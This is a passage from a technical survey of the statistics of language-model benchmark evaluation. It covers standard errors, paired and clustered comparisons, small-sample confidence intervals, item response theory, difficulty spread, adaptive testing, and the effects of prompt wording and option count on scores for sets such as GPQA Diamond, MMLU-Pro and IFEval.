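Miller also miscalculates ω². The paper assumes that the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.5 and derives a value of 1/9, but that correlation gives 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of 1/3. Using 1/12 lowers the figure for GPQA Diamond from 13.3 to 12.8 with one answer and from 7.6 to 6.8 with ten.

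### How real results change the table

The table is on the whole too pessimistic because of the assumptions that success rates are evenly spread and that models are correlated to the degree used here. Sida Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. At 50% accuracy this is 0.25, against 0.44 under Miller's values. Using 0.25 would lower every figure in the one-answer column by a quarter, to 1.3 points for MMLU-Pro and 10.0 for GPQA Diamond.

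Real models' right and wrong answers are more strongly correlated than Miller's example assumes. His values imply a correlation of only 0.11 between two models. Kotawala took the ten highest-scoring models on MMLU-Pro from the second Open LLM Leaderboard and found correlations of 0.45 to 0.99 between models with neighbouring scores.

| Ranks on MMLU-Pro | Gap | Questions that only one model got right | Questions needed to detect a gap of this size |
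|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 points | 360 | 778 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 52 | 34,092 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 2,947 | 433 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 3,134 | 5,787 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 1,471 | 13,086 |

The gap between ranks 5 and 6 is slightly larger than the one between ranks 2 and 3, but detecting it takes seven times as many questions. The models at ranks 2 and 3 have closely related names and almost always agree, which makes a small gap between them easier to detect. On MMLU-Pro the minimum detectable difference ranges from about 0.2 points for near-copies to 1.3 points for unrelated models.

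Kotawala calls four of the nine gaps unresolved, because resolving them would take more questions than MMLU-Pro has. This standard is stricter than an ordinary test at the 5% level, which only three of the nine gaps fail. The gap between ranks 8 and 9, for example, counts as unresolved even though its p-value is 0.008. Across 40 comparisons on older benchmarks, every gap of two points or less was unresolved and every gap above five points was resolved.

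The minimum detectable difference also depends on accuracy. At 95%, p(1 − p) is 0.0475, and the minimum detectable difference on GPQA Diamond falls to 4.3 points. This is still too large to help much in comparing today's best models, which score above 95% and so have less than five points left to gain. Near the chance level the rule no longer holds, because there is little reason for different models' guesses to agree. Sida Wang found that the noise for such models is closer to that of unrelated models. For two models that score about 30% on Diamond, the minimum detectable difference would then be 12.9 points, close to Miller's figure.

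Repeated answers often help more than Miller's values suggest. On MATH-500, Sida Wang had about 1,000 answers from each model to each question, and the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half that due to the answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired test with one answer per question. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing and averaging repeated answers together reduced it to between 2 and 4.

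Averaging changes what the score means. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 90% chance, scoring each model's most frequent answer could bring both close to 100%. With enough answers, even a trivial difference in average accuracy becomes statistically significant.

The number of questions needed to tell two models apart depends on more than a benchmark's difficulty. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates how many questions it takes to show that a compressed model scores within two points of the original. MMLU needs nearly three times as many as GPQA, although GPQA is harder, because compression changed the results on 14% of MMLU questions and only about 5% of GPQA questions. Difficulty does affect how useful a single question is, since one that every model gets right or every model gets wrong cannot separate them.

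Many current tests are much smaller than these. By Sida Wang's rule, the minimum detectable difference at 50% accuracy, with one attempt per task, is 17 points for the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 22 points for the 40 tasks in the hard subset of CritPt v2. Wang argues that the usual statistics apply once models succeed on some tasks and fail on others, though some people may accept such small samples because nobody can pass a hard task by guessing. Wang agrees that one success is impressive if the task is an important unsolved problem.

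### Questions that come in groups

All the formulas so far treat questions as independent. Reading tests often break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, so that a model that misunderstands the passage gets them all wrong. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum runs over every pair of different questions i and j in the same group, or cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the sum is about zero and has almost no effect. If they rise and fall together, each cluster counts for little more than one question.

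Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three older benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

BBH and MuSR have few clusters and many questions in each. BBH averages about 283 questions for each of its 23 tasks. A common approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the cluster size and r is the correlation between questions in the same cluster. If r were only 0.05, BBH's variance would rise by a factor of 15, and its 6,511 questions would give about as much precision as 430 independent ones. MuSR's 756 questions can measure how well a model solves its three kinds of puzzle,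 but three kinds are a small sample of reasoning tasks.

The correction is needed if the result is meant to cover reasoning tasks in general, because the 23 tasks are then a sample of those tasks. If the result is meant to cover only further questions from the same 23 tasks, the tasks are fixed and no correction is needed.

When Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as clusters, the number of unresolved gaps between adjacent models in the top ten rose from four to six, out of nine. Randomly formed clusters left the number at four, so the increase reflects the subjects. Resolving the 6.61-point gap between ranks 4 and 5 required 433 questions without clustering and 13,621 with it, because the gap came mainly from particular subjects. The fourth-ranked model still reliably leads the fifth on MMLU-Pro's own mix of subjects, but it might not on a different mix.

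### Small tests and scores near 100%

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulations to test how well this interval works with few questions. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this five times. Because they knew the true accuracies, they could count how often the intervals contained them.

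With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. This is partly because the formula is unreliable when a model's score is near 0% or 100%. For example, a model that answers all 15 questions of a mathematics contest correctly has an estimated standard error of zero, even though its true accuracy could be below 100%.

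Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval moves the centre towards 50% and never has zero width:

centre = (s̄ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n + z²/4n²)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The Beta-Bernoulli interval starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After S correct answers out of n, the probabilities follow a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%. For 15 correct answers out of 15, the Wilson interval runs from 80% to 100% and the Beta-Bernoulli interval from 79% to 99.8%.

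The simulation slightly favours the Beta-Bernoulli method because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data with the same even spread of accuracies that the method assumes. This match guarantees that its coverage is correct on average. The Wilson interval also did well, without this advantage. In further tests with other spreads, the Bayesian methods, including Beta-Bernoulli, generally did no worse than the usual interval.

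Miller considers the central limit theorem adequate for any test with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands, but they would use the alternatives everywhere because these are as good on large tests and better on small ones. The choice makes little difference for a single score on any of the six sets. For example, a model with 188 correct answers on GPQA Diamond gets an interval of 91.9% to 98.0% from the usual formula and 91.0% to 97.2% from Wilson's. The choice matters more for a single year's contest or a score close to 100%.

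The two papers disagree more seriously about clusters. Miller recommends the clustered standard error as a general remedy, but in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues it also gave intervals that were too narrow when data were scarce. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage. The test again favoured the Bayesian method, because the data were simulated from the same model that it fitted. But small numbers are a problem for BBH and MuSR whatever the method, because their few kinds of task provide little information about how much tasks in general vary.

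### The noise in the six-way average

The six sets contain different questions, so the errors in their normalised scores are roughly independent. The standard error of the Open LLM Leaderboard's average is therefore one sixth of the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors:

SE = (1/6) × √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE₆²)

The table uses a variance of 1/4 for each answer, the maximum for a right-or-wrong score. It applies the leaderboard's rescaling and its equal weights for the subtasks of BBH and MuSR, uses a prompt-level score for IFEval, and leaves out the rule that raised negative scores to zero.

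| Benchmark | Standard error after rescaling | Share of the average's variance |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 3.0 points | 35% |
| MuSR | 2.9 | 34% |
| IFEval | 2.1 | 18% |
| MATH, Level 5 | 1.4 | 7% |
| BBH | 1.0 | 4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.5 | 1% |
| Six-way average | 0.84 | |

GPQA, MuSR and IFEval together account for 87% of the variance. Rescaling increases the share from GPQA and MuSR because it stretches their random errors along with their scores. GPQA also repeats questions, so if a model answers each copy in the same way, its 1,192 answers provide only as much information as about 490 independent ones.

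MMLU-Pro's size contributes almost nothing to the precision of the average. If Hugging Face had used only 1,000 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, the standard error would have risen from 0.84 to 0.89. Doubling the number of GPQA questions would have lowered it to 0.76.

At 50% accuracy, Sida Wang's rule gives a standard error of about 0.84 points for the gap between two models as well, so the minimum detectable difference in the average is about 2.4 points. Qwen2-72B-Instruct's 6.35-point lead at launch is well above this. A half-point lead would be too small to detect unless the two models were near-copies that agreed on most questions.

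Sida Wang warns that averaging a test of about 10,000 questions with one of about 100 probably gives a worse result than using the large test alone. He proposes dividing each gap by its standard error, which gives a z-score, and combining the z-scores instead:

z = Σ wᵢzᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ²)

where wᵢ is the weight given to test i, with equal weights as the default. This keeps a small test from drowning out a large one. However, the result measures the strength of the evidence for a difference and not its size, and the same gap produces a higher z-score on a longer test. MMLU-Pro could dominate the comparison for that reason alone, which defeats the purpose of a suite meant to cover several abilities.

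These calculations cover only errors that come from the questions and answers. Differences in hardware and evaluation procedure can also change a score, even when the model and questions stay the same (*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*).

### Luck at the top of a long ranking

A significance test with a 5% risk of a false alarm has that risk in every comparison. The leaderboard's 4,576 models form more than ten million pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, about half a million pairs would show a significant difference.

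The top model's score is also likely to be inflated by luck. Suppose a leaderboard has 100 equally able models, and the gap between any two has a standard error of 0.84 points. The chance error in each model's score then has a standard deviation of 0.84/√2, or 0.59 points. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the winner would score about 1.5 points above its true accuracy. With 1,000 models the excess would be about 1.9 points. The effect is smaller on a leaderboard full of near-copies, because they share much of their chance error, but a developer who submits many versions and advertises the best one still benefits.

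The Bonferroni correction controls false alarms by dividing the 5% risk among the comparisons. For 40 comparisons, Kotawala calculates that a gap must exceed 3.23 standard errors instead of 1.96, and that detecting it takes 2.11 times as many questions. For all 45 pairs among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, the factor is 2.14. Kotawala leaves the number of unresolved pairs of neighbouring models at four, but the correction should raise it to five, because separating ranks 5 and 6 would take about 12,400 questions and MMLU-Pro has 12,032.

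The correction makes it harder to declare a winner, but it does not remove the luck from the winner's score. Retesting the leading models on new questions removes that luck, because a model that led by chance is unlikely to be as lucky again.

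## What item-by-item results show about difficulty

Two models with the same score may have answered different questions correctly. A table with a row for each model and a column for each question can record which ones each model got right, using 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers can use this table to estimate how hard each question was for the models tested and how well it distinguishes between them.

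### One scale for items and models

The usual method is item response theory, a family of statistical formulas that psychologists developed for exams. The simplest is the one-parameter model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. A language model has a 50% chance of correctly answering an item whose difficulty equals its ability, a 73% chance if the item is one point easier and a 95% chance if it is three points easier. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table. Under this formula, two language models that get the same number of items right receive the same ability estimate, even if they got different items right.

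A fuller version adds two parameters:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The guessing parameter, c, is the chance of success by guessing alone. The table gives the formula's results for a weak model with an ability of 0 and a strong one with an ability of 2.

| Item | b | a | c | Weak model | Strong model | Difference |
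|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 1 | 0 | 88% | 98% | 10 points |
| Between the two models | 1 | 1 | 0 | 27% | 73% | 46 |
| Same, high discrimination | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5% | 95% | 91 |
| Same, four options | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 45% | 80% | 35 |
| Hard | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2% | 12% | 10 |

All these versions assume that one ordering of the items by difficulty holds for every model. *Zipbench* (2026), which describes a way to shorten benchmarks, found that a single ordering was consistent with the answers of 20 mainstream models on MMLU-Pro. The same ordering cannot hold for specialised models such as InternMath-20B-Plus, which did better than Llama-2-70B on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions but worse on its history questions. The assumption also fails across benchmarks. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed 858 items from the six benchmarks of the first Open LLM Leaderboard and found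 three separate abilities, which it labels quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and misconception resistance.

### Why scores near 95% separate models poorly

The precision of an ability estimate depends on Fisher information, which adds up over items. In the one-parameter item response model, an item contributes p(1 − p), where p is the language model's chance of answering it correctly. The contribution is 0.25 when that chance is 50% and 0.0475 when it is 95%.

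Suppose that two models differ in ability by a small amount δ and answer n items of equal difficulty once each. The gap between their scores is about p(1 − p)δ, and its standard error is √(2p(1 − p)/n). For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, it must be 2.80 standard errors, which gives

n = 15.7 / (δ² p(1 − p)).

With δ = 0.2, models near 50% score about 47.5% and 52.5%, and telling them apart takes about 1,570 items. Near 95%, the same difference in ability produces scores of about 94.5% and 95.5%, and telling them apart takes about 8,250 items, or 5.3 times as many. More items are needed because the gap between the scores shrinks by a factor of 5.3, while the random error shrinks by a factor of only 2.3. The smaller random error is why the minimum detectable difference on GPQA Diamond falls as scores rise.

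Real items vary in difficulty, which further reduces the information a test provides at a given average score, because an item that a model always gets right adds none. A model could score 95% on GPQA Diamond by always answering 178 questions correctly and having an even chance on the other 20. Its ability estimate would be only as precise as one from a test of 20 questions matched to its ability.

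Guessing also reduces the information an item gives, mainly for weak models. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for an item's information when guessing is possible. The table, calculated with this formula, shows how many items a test needs relative to the best case, in which there is no guessing and a model has a 50% chance of knowing the answer.

| Format | Model knows 5% of answers | 50% | 95% |
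|---|---|---|---|
| No guessing (MATH) | 5.3 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Ten options (MMLU-Pro) | 17 | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| Four options (GPQA) | 40 | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| Two options (MuSR murder mysteries) | 111 | 3.0 | 10.8 |

Very hard multiple-choice questions are therefore poor for comparing weak models. If GPQA Diamond's questions were all equally hard, the benchmark would best distinguish between models that score around 68%. It would distinguish between models near GPT-4's 2023 score of 35.7% roughly as poorly as between models that score around 95% today.

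### How difficulty is spread within each set

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent measurements, with difficulty estimates for every item in 25 benchmarks. For 21 of these, the team ran 12 open-weight models, from SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters to Qwen3.5 with 397 billion. They divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers by score, drew one model from each, and added one from the top and one from the bottom. Each model answered each item 32 times on four small mathematics contests, 8 times on the other mathematics sets and 4 times on everything else. For the remaining four benchmarks, which test agents, the team used results that others had published.

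They fitted the one-parameter model, with a guessing parameter for multiple-choice sets, and rescaled each benchmark's difficulties so that its easiest item is at 0 and its hardest at 1. They then calculated two measures. The first is the average distance by which items would have to move to be evenly spread:

mismatch = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ − (i − ½)/n|

where zᵢ is the difficulty of the i-th easiest of n items. The second is the largest gap between neighbouring difficulties. For example, four items at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 have a mismatch of 0.24 and a largest gap of 0.8. If almost all items had the same middling difficulty, the mismatch would be about 0.25.

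| Set | Items | Mismatch with an even spread | Largest gap | Five largest gaps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| IFEval | 541 | 0.159 | 0.046 | 0.189 |
| MMLU-Pro, biology | 717 | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.151 |
| MMLU-Pro, physics | 1,299 | 0.121 | 0.035 | 0.157 |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 1,132 | 0.114 | 0.072 | 0.192 |
| BBH, logical deduction, 5 objects | 250 | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.332 |
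| BBH, logical deduction, 3 objects | 250 | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.294 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.263 |
| BBH, logical deduction, 7 objects | 250 | 0.077 | 0.059 | 0.279 |
| AIME 2024, for comparison | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |

The BBH tasks here are puzzles about the order of three, five or seven objects. MuSR was not among the 25 benchmarks.

The items in MATH-500 and IFEval are the most concentrated, while those in GPQA Diamond are among the most evenly spread. Their mismatch values differ by much more than the standard deviation of about 0.011. The largest gap is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 0.017 to 0.041, so its values of 0.046 for IFEval and 0.066 for GPQA Diamond are indistinguishable. Neither measure shows whether a set leans towards easy or hard items. Each set also has its own scale from 0 to 1, so the table does not show which sets are harder.

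Sun and colleagues prove that the mismatch limits how much a benchmark can distort a comparison between models. Suppose one model's lead over another grows steadily from zero on the easiest items to 20 points on the hardest. With a mismatch of 0.164, the lead on MATH-500 would differ from the lead on an evenly spread test by at most 0.164 × 20, or about 3.3 points. A model that led by more than that on the even test would therefore also lead on MATH-500.

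### What a gap can hide

Their theorem on gaps concerns whether a developer can detect that a model has improved during training. Suppose the model gets better only on items within a certain band of difficulty. If the band is no wider than the benchmark's largest gap in difficulty between items, it may contain no items, and repeating the test would not reveal the improvement. If the band is wider than that gap, it must contain at least one item, and enough repeated answers to that item will reveal the improvement.

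The proof relies on a worst case in which success rises sharply on items inside the band and not at all on items just outside it. This seems unlikely in practice, because most real improvements probably spread to items of similar difficulty. Such a local improvement also contradicts the one-parameter model that Sun and colleagues used to estimate the difficulties, in which a higher ability raises the chance of success on every item.

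Filling a gap in difficulty also barely changes the overall score. The same paper describes BenchFill, which uses a language model to rewrite existing items until one has the difficulty needed to fill a gap. Adding three new items reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% in IFEval and by 30% in MMLU-Pro's biology questions. But three items out of 544 can change an IFEval score by at most 0.6 points, so a developer would have to look at those items separately to benefit from them.

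### Is an even spread the right target?

Sun and colleagues propose spreading test items evenly across the difficulty scale as a default for evaluators who have no particular use in mind. If an evaluator knows a model's average lead across the scale but not where the lead occurs, any uneven test might put most of its items where the lead is small. Sun and colleagues prove that only an even spread guarantees that the test will show the full average lead.

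The argument is partly circular, because the average lead already gives every part of the scale equal weight. Stretching the hard end of the scale would make a different set of items count as evenly spread, and the same proof would support that set instead. Two extreme items also set the scale's 0 and 1, and one of them might be a question that every model fails because its answer key is wrong.

In a practical test, they removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks to make each more even, then compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the average ranking from the other seven. The average correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, but only to 0.895 when they removed items at random. On MATH-500 it rose from 0.930 to 0.958. About 60% of the average gain comes from Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. The average for the other seven benchmarks rose only from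 0.932 to 0.950, which is a small change in a ranking of 12 models.

An even spread of difficulty suits a test for models of widely varying ability. Comparing the best models with one another requires questions near their level, because all of them would be able to answer most of the questions in an evenly spread test. Sun and colleagues accept an uneven spread if it suits the test's purpose.

### Estimates that rest on 12 models

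To check whether 12 models were enough, Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulties again, leaving out a different model each time. The new estimates correlated with the originals at 0.99 on average and never below 0.91, so no single model determined the result. This is weaker evidence that 12 different models would give the same difficulties, because each repeat kept 11 of the original models.

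The estimates for individual items are still rough. On most sets, each item's difficulty is estimated from 48 answers. Even if these were all independent and every model had a 50% chance of answering correctly, the standard error would be 0.29 points on the ability scale. A model's four answers to the same question tend to agree, so the effective number of answers is probably closer to 12, which would raise the standard error to 0.58.

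Having few answers per item also creates gaps between difficulty estimates. The one-parameter model gives the same difficulty to items with the same number of correct answers. IFEval's 541 prompts have totals from 0 to 48, so they can have at most 49 different difficulties, and the largest gap between their estimates must be at least 0.021 even if their true difficulties are perfectly evenly spread. Across the 25 benchmarks, the largest gap was typically 3.85 times what a random sample from an even spread would produce, but some of that excess may come from the estimation method.

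In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) used far more data, estimating the difficulty of 1,396 BBH items from the answers of 3,811 models. The standard error of these estimates is about 0.03 at best. They then had a language model compare hard items with easy ones and propose explanations, which they tested on other items. Items that require ordering at least five things were 1.43 points harder than the rest, and items whose answer depends on working out the full order were 1.35 points harder. So difficulty in these tasks depends largely on how much a model has to keep track of, as one would expect from the three-, five- and seven-object versions.

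The assumption of a single scale of ability also fits some sets better than others. Sun and colleagues counted how often a stronger model did worse than a weaker one on the same item. This happened in 6% of comparisons on MATH-500, 16% to 18% in the three MMLU-Pro subjects, 22% on IFEval and 25% on GPQA Diamond. Lucky guesses explain part of the figure for GPQA but not the one for IFEval, where the model writes its answer. On IFEval, different models may fail on different kinds of instruction. Sun and colleagues used a single scale partly because formulas with two or three separate abilities mostly failed to give stable estimates from so few models.

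### Difficulty and discrimination are different things

Zhou, Huang and colleagues also used 12 models, mostly strong ones from around 2024, and ranked 11 benchmarks by the average properties of their items. Headroom in the table measures how steeply success would still rise with ability at the best model's level.

| Rank among 11 benchmarks | Difficulty | Discrimination | Headroom | Information |
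|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| MATH | 4 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| BBH | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

GPQA Diamond has the lowest discrimination but the most information, because a highly discriminating item is informative only about models whose ability is close to its difficulty. MATH problems sharply separated weak models from strong ones but did little to distinguish between strong models. Success rates on GPQA questions rose slowly with ability and were still rising among the strongest models.

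This study estimated four parameters for every item, including "feasibility", the highest success rate that even an ideal model could reach. Each item had only 12 right-or-wrong results, which is very little data for four parameters. When strong models fail a question, the formula can fit the result by rating the question either very hard or impossible, and 12 results are rarely enough to tell which is right. Zhou, Huang and colleagues took GPQA Diamond's low feasibility estimates as a sign of poorly specified questions. The best models have since passed 95% on it, so unless they had learned the answers, most of those questions must have been hard rather than impossible.

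Choosing items by their information may still be useful. When the weak models were left out, a ranking based on all 41,871 items had a correlation of only 0.24 with one based on human preferences. A ranking based on the 1,000 most informative items reached 0.90. These figures correspond to seven models, or 21 pairs. The ranking from all items put 13 pairs in the same order as human preferences did, and the ranking from the 1,000 items did so for 20. The improvement is large but rests on very few models.

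### Shorter and adaptive tests

A test can be shorter if some items are much more informative than others. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) grouped MMLU's items by their estimated properties and picked one to represent each of 100 groups. A new model answers those 100 items, and the formula predicts its results on the rest. The estimates were within about two points of the full score on average. A random sample would need roughly 400 items to match that accuracy. An error of about two points is small enough to place a model roughly on a leaderboard, but too large to separate models with similar scores.

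Another shortened test, metabench, has the 858 items mentioned earlier, only 93 of which come from HellaSwag's 10,042 items. *SparseEval* (2026) argues that methods like these use the data poorly when results from thousands of models are available, and proposes a different way to choose items.

Both tests give every model the same items. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts the test to each model, as some computerised exams do for students. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of the model's ability, then picks the unused item that gives the most information at that level. A correct answer usually leads to a harder item and a wrong one to an easier item. The items' difficulty and discrimination values came from the results of 102 other models.

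The test covered six models at many points during their training. It used two measures, and lower is better on both. The first was the error when a model's result on one benchmark was used to predict its rank on another that tests a similar ability. The second was how much the result varied from one point in training to the next.

| Method | Items per benchmark | Error in predicted rank | Fluctuation during training |
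|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 100 | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random items, accuracy | 500 | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8 | 30.5 |
| metabench | 143 on average | 8.7 | 17.9 |
| Adaptive test | 50 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Adaptive test | 100 | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Fifty adaptively chosen items predicted rank slightly better than 500 random ones, and their results fluctuated less. Most of the improvement in prediction came from estimating ability instead of accuracy, while most of the stability came from choosing items adaptively. Adaptive selection also tends to leave out items with wrong answer keys, because they usually do a poor job of separating strong models from weak ones.

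The tests used the first leaderboard's six benchmarks, so they are only indirect evidence about the six that replaced them. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) has since applied the method to safety benchmarks. Adaptive testing gives models different items, which rules out the paired comparison that makes small gaps between models easier to detect.

The method is also weakest for the newest models. Items that none of the 102 models solved all get the same, highest difficulty. The program soon gives these items to a model better than all 102, but has no basis for ranking them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly. Choosing items differently can't help if a benchmark has none at the right level.

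### Signal and noise during training

Developers often choose between two sets of training data by training small models on each and keeping the data that gives the better score. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured which benchmarks are reliable enough for this. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar computing power, divided by the group's average score. They define noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over the last stretch of its training, divided by its average score. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise explained 63% of the variation in how often small models' scores correctly predicted the ranking of larger models, while neither signal nor noise alone was much use for explaining it.

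The table shows the ratio for four sizes of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with the original MMLU for comparison.

| Benchmark | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 16.3 | 17.4 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| MMLU | 14.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| MATH | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| MATH-500 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

MMLU-Pro has a clear advantage over MMLU except for the smallest models, where the two are close. MATH is too hard for the smallest models and becomes useful at 7 billion parameters. At 32 billion parameters, MATH-500 has similar signal to the full set but 2.2 times the noise. If the noise depended only on the number of problems, having a tenth as many would have raised it 3.2 times, so some of it must come from changes in the model that affect many problems at once.

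More questions do not always make a benchmark less noisy. One with about 30,000 machine-written questions was noisier than a set of 300 school science questions from ARC-Easy. These ratios also depend on which models are compared, sometimes as few as eight, and they apply to base models, not finished chatbots.

A hard benchmark can still be useful for weak models if it is scored differently. Heineman and colleagues measured the probability a model assigned to the text of the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers. For small models on MATH, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.9 to 88.6. They also used models with 150 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with about 1 billion. Accuracy on MATH predicted the right order for 51% of pairs, which is about chance, while the probability measure did so for 90%.

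### Where the six sets stand in late 2026

None of the six sets still separates the best models well. The top scorers on GPQA Diamond have fewer than ten questions left to get right. Artificial Analysis has dropped GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and MATH-500 from its index. BBH and IFEval were already too easy for leading models in 2025.

The results differ for open-weight models of varied sizes. For each set, Sun and colleagues averaged 4p(1 − p) over their 12 models, where p is a model's score. The average is 1 if every model scores 50% and 0 if every model scores 0% or 100%. The last column gives the score that would produce the same average if all 12 models had that score.

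| Set | Average of 4p(1 − p) | Equivalent score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.84 | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro, three science subjects | 0.62 to 0.69 | 78% to 81% |
| IFEval | 0.66 | 79% |
| MATH-500 | 0.46 | 87% |
| BBH, logical deduction | 0.34 to 0.45 | 87% to 90% |

The figure for GPQA Diamond looks better than it is, because a model that only guesses scores 25% and counts as 0.75. Diamond is informative for mid-range open models, but its 198 questions are enough to confirm only large differences between them. MMLU-Pro is the strongest of the six for small and medium-sized models because it has many items, a low chance score and a high signal-to-noise ratio. MATH-500 scores are probably near the bottom for the weakest models and near the top for the strongest, so the benchmark can sort models into broad classes but not rank the strong ones.

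IFEval still distinguishes between smaller models, although some of the differences may reflect training on its 25 types of instruction. BBH's logic puzzles now show little difference between models, except when the puzzles have seven objects or the models are weak. The evidence is thinnest for MuSR because none of these studies includes item-level estimates for it. Its murder mysteries have only two options, so each one provides less information about a model than an equally difficult question in any of the other sets.

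## Experiments that change the format and keep the questions

Item-by-item results show which questions are hard for a model, but not why. The difficulty may come from a question's content or from its format, such as the wording of the prompt, the number of options, or whether one correct attempt is enough. Researchers separate the two by giving the same models the same questions in two formats. Any change in score must then come from the altered feature or from random variation in the answers.

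This design does not show which version measures ability better. Some features are also hard to change without changing others. For example, adding options lengthens the prompt, and new numbers in a mathematics problem may make the arithmetic harder.

### Prompt wording and option order

Wang and colleagues tested models with 24 different but reasonable prompts. On MMLU, the choice of prompt usually changed a model's score by 4 to 5 points, and by as much as 10.98. On MMLU-Pro, it usually changed the score by about 2 points, and never by more than 3.74.

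These ranges run from the worst prompt to the best, so they overstate the error from using any single prompt. If the effects of prompts follow a bell curve, the range across 24 of them is about 3.9 standard deviations. A range of 2 points then implies a standard deviation of about half a point, close to MMLU-Pro's standard error of 0.46. Adding questions reduces the standard error but not the effect of the prompt.

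On MMLU, changing the prompt affected some models more than others, and at least one model's range of scores was more than twice the usual size. Such unequal effects can change a ranking. Wang and colleagues suspected that MMLU is less stable than MMLU-Pro because it has only three distractors per question, but their comparison can't confirm this because the two benchmarks also have different questions.

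A benchmark score can stay stable while many individual answers change. In an experiment from *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), four models answered about 400 questions from three older benchmarks, each in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, two answers to the same question were more likely to differ in correctness if they came from different wordings than if they came from the same one. On TruthfulQA, for example, answers from the small Qwen-3 8B differed 6.6% of the time within one wording and 17.2% of the time across wordings. Many of these changes cancel out in an average because a new wording makes some answers right and others wrong.

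The order of the options also affects scores. *ABCD* (2026) reports that many models do best on MMLU-Pro with the options in their published order, and that small changes in the position of the answer cause substantial drops. The paper attributes this to a preference for certain positions. Memorization is another possible cause, since a model that had seen the public test in training would also do best with the original order. Either way, shuffling the options lowers some models' scores more than others.

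### Adding wrong options

*CLEAR* (2026), a study of language models in medicine, varies the number of distractors on medical exam questions. The table shows two models' results on one set, MedQA. The corrected columns estimate the share of questions each model answered correctly without guessing, assuming that it guessed on all the others.

| Options | Gemma-3 1B | Corrected for guessing | Llama-3.1 8B | Corrected for guessing |
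|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.9% | 4% | 77.3% | 55% |
| 3 | 35.8% | 4% | 68.3% | 52% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 6% | 62.1% | 49% |
| 5 | 24.7% | 6% | 56.8% | 46% |

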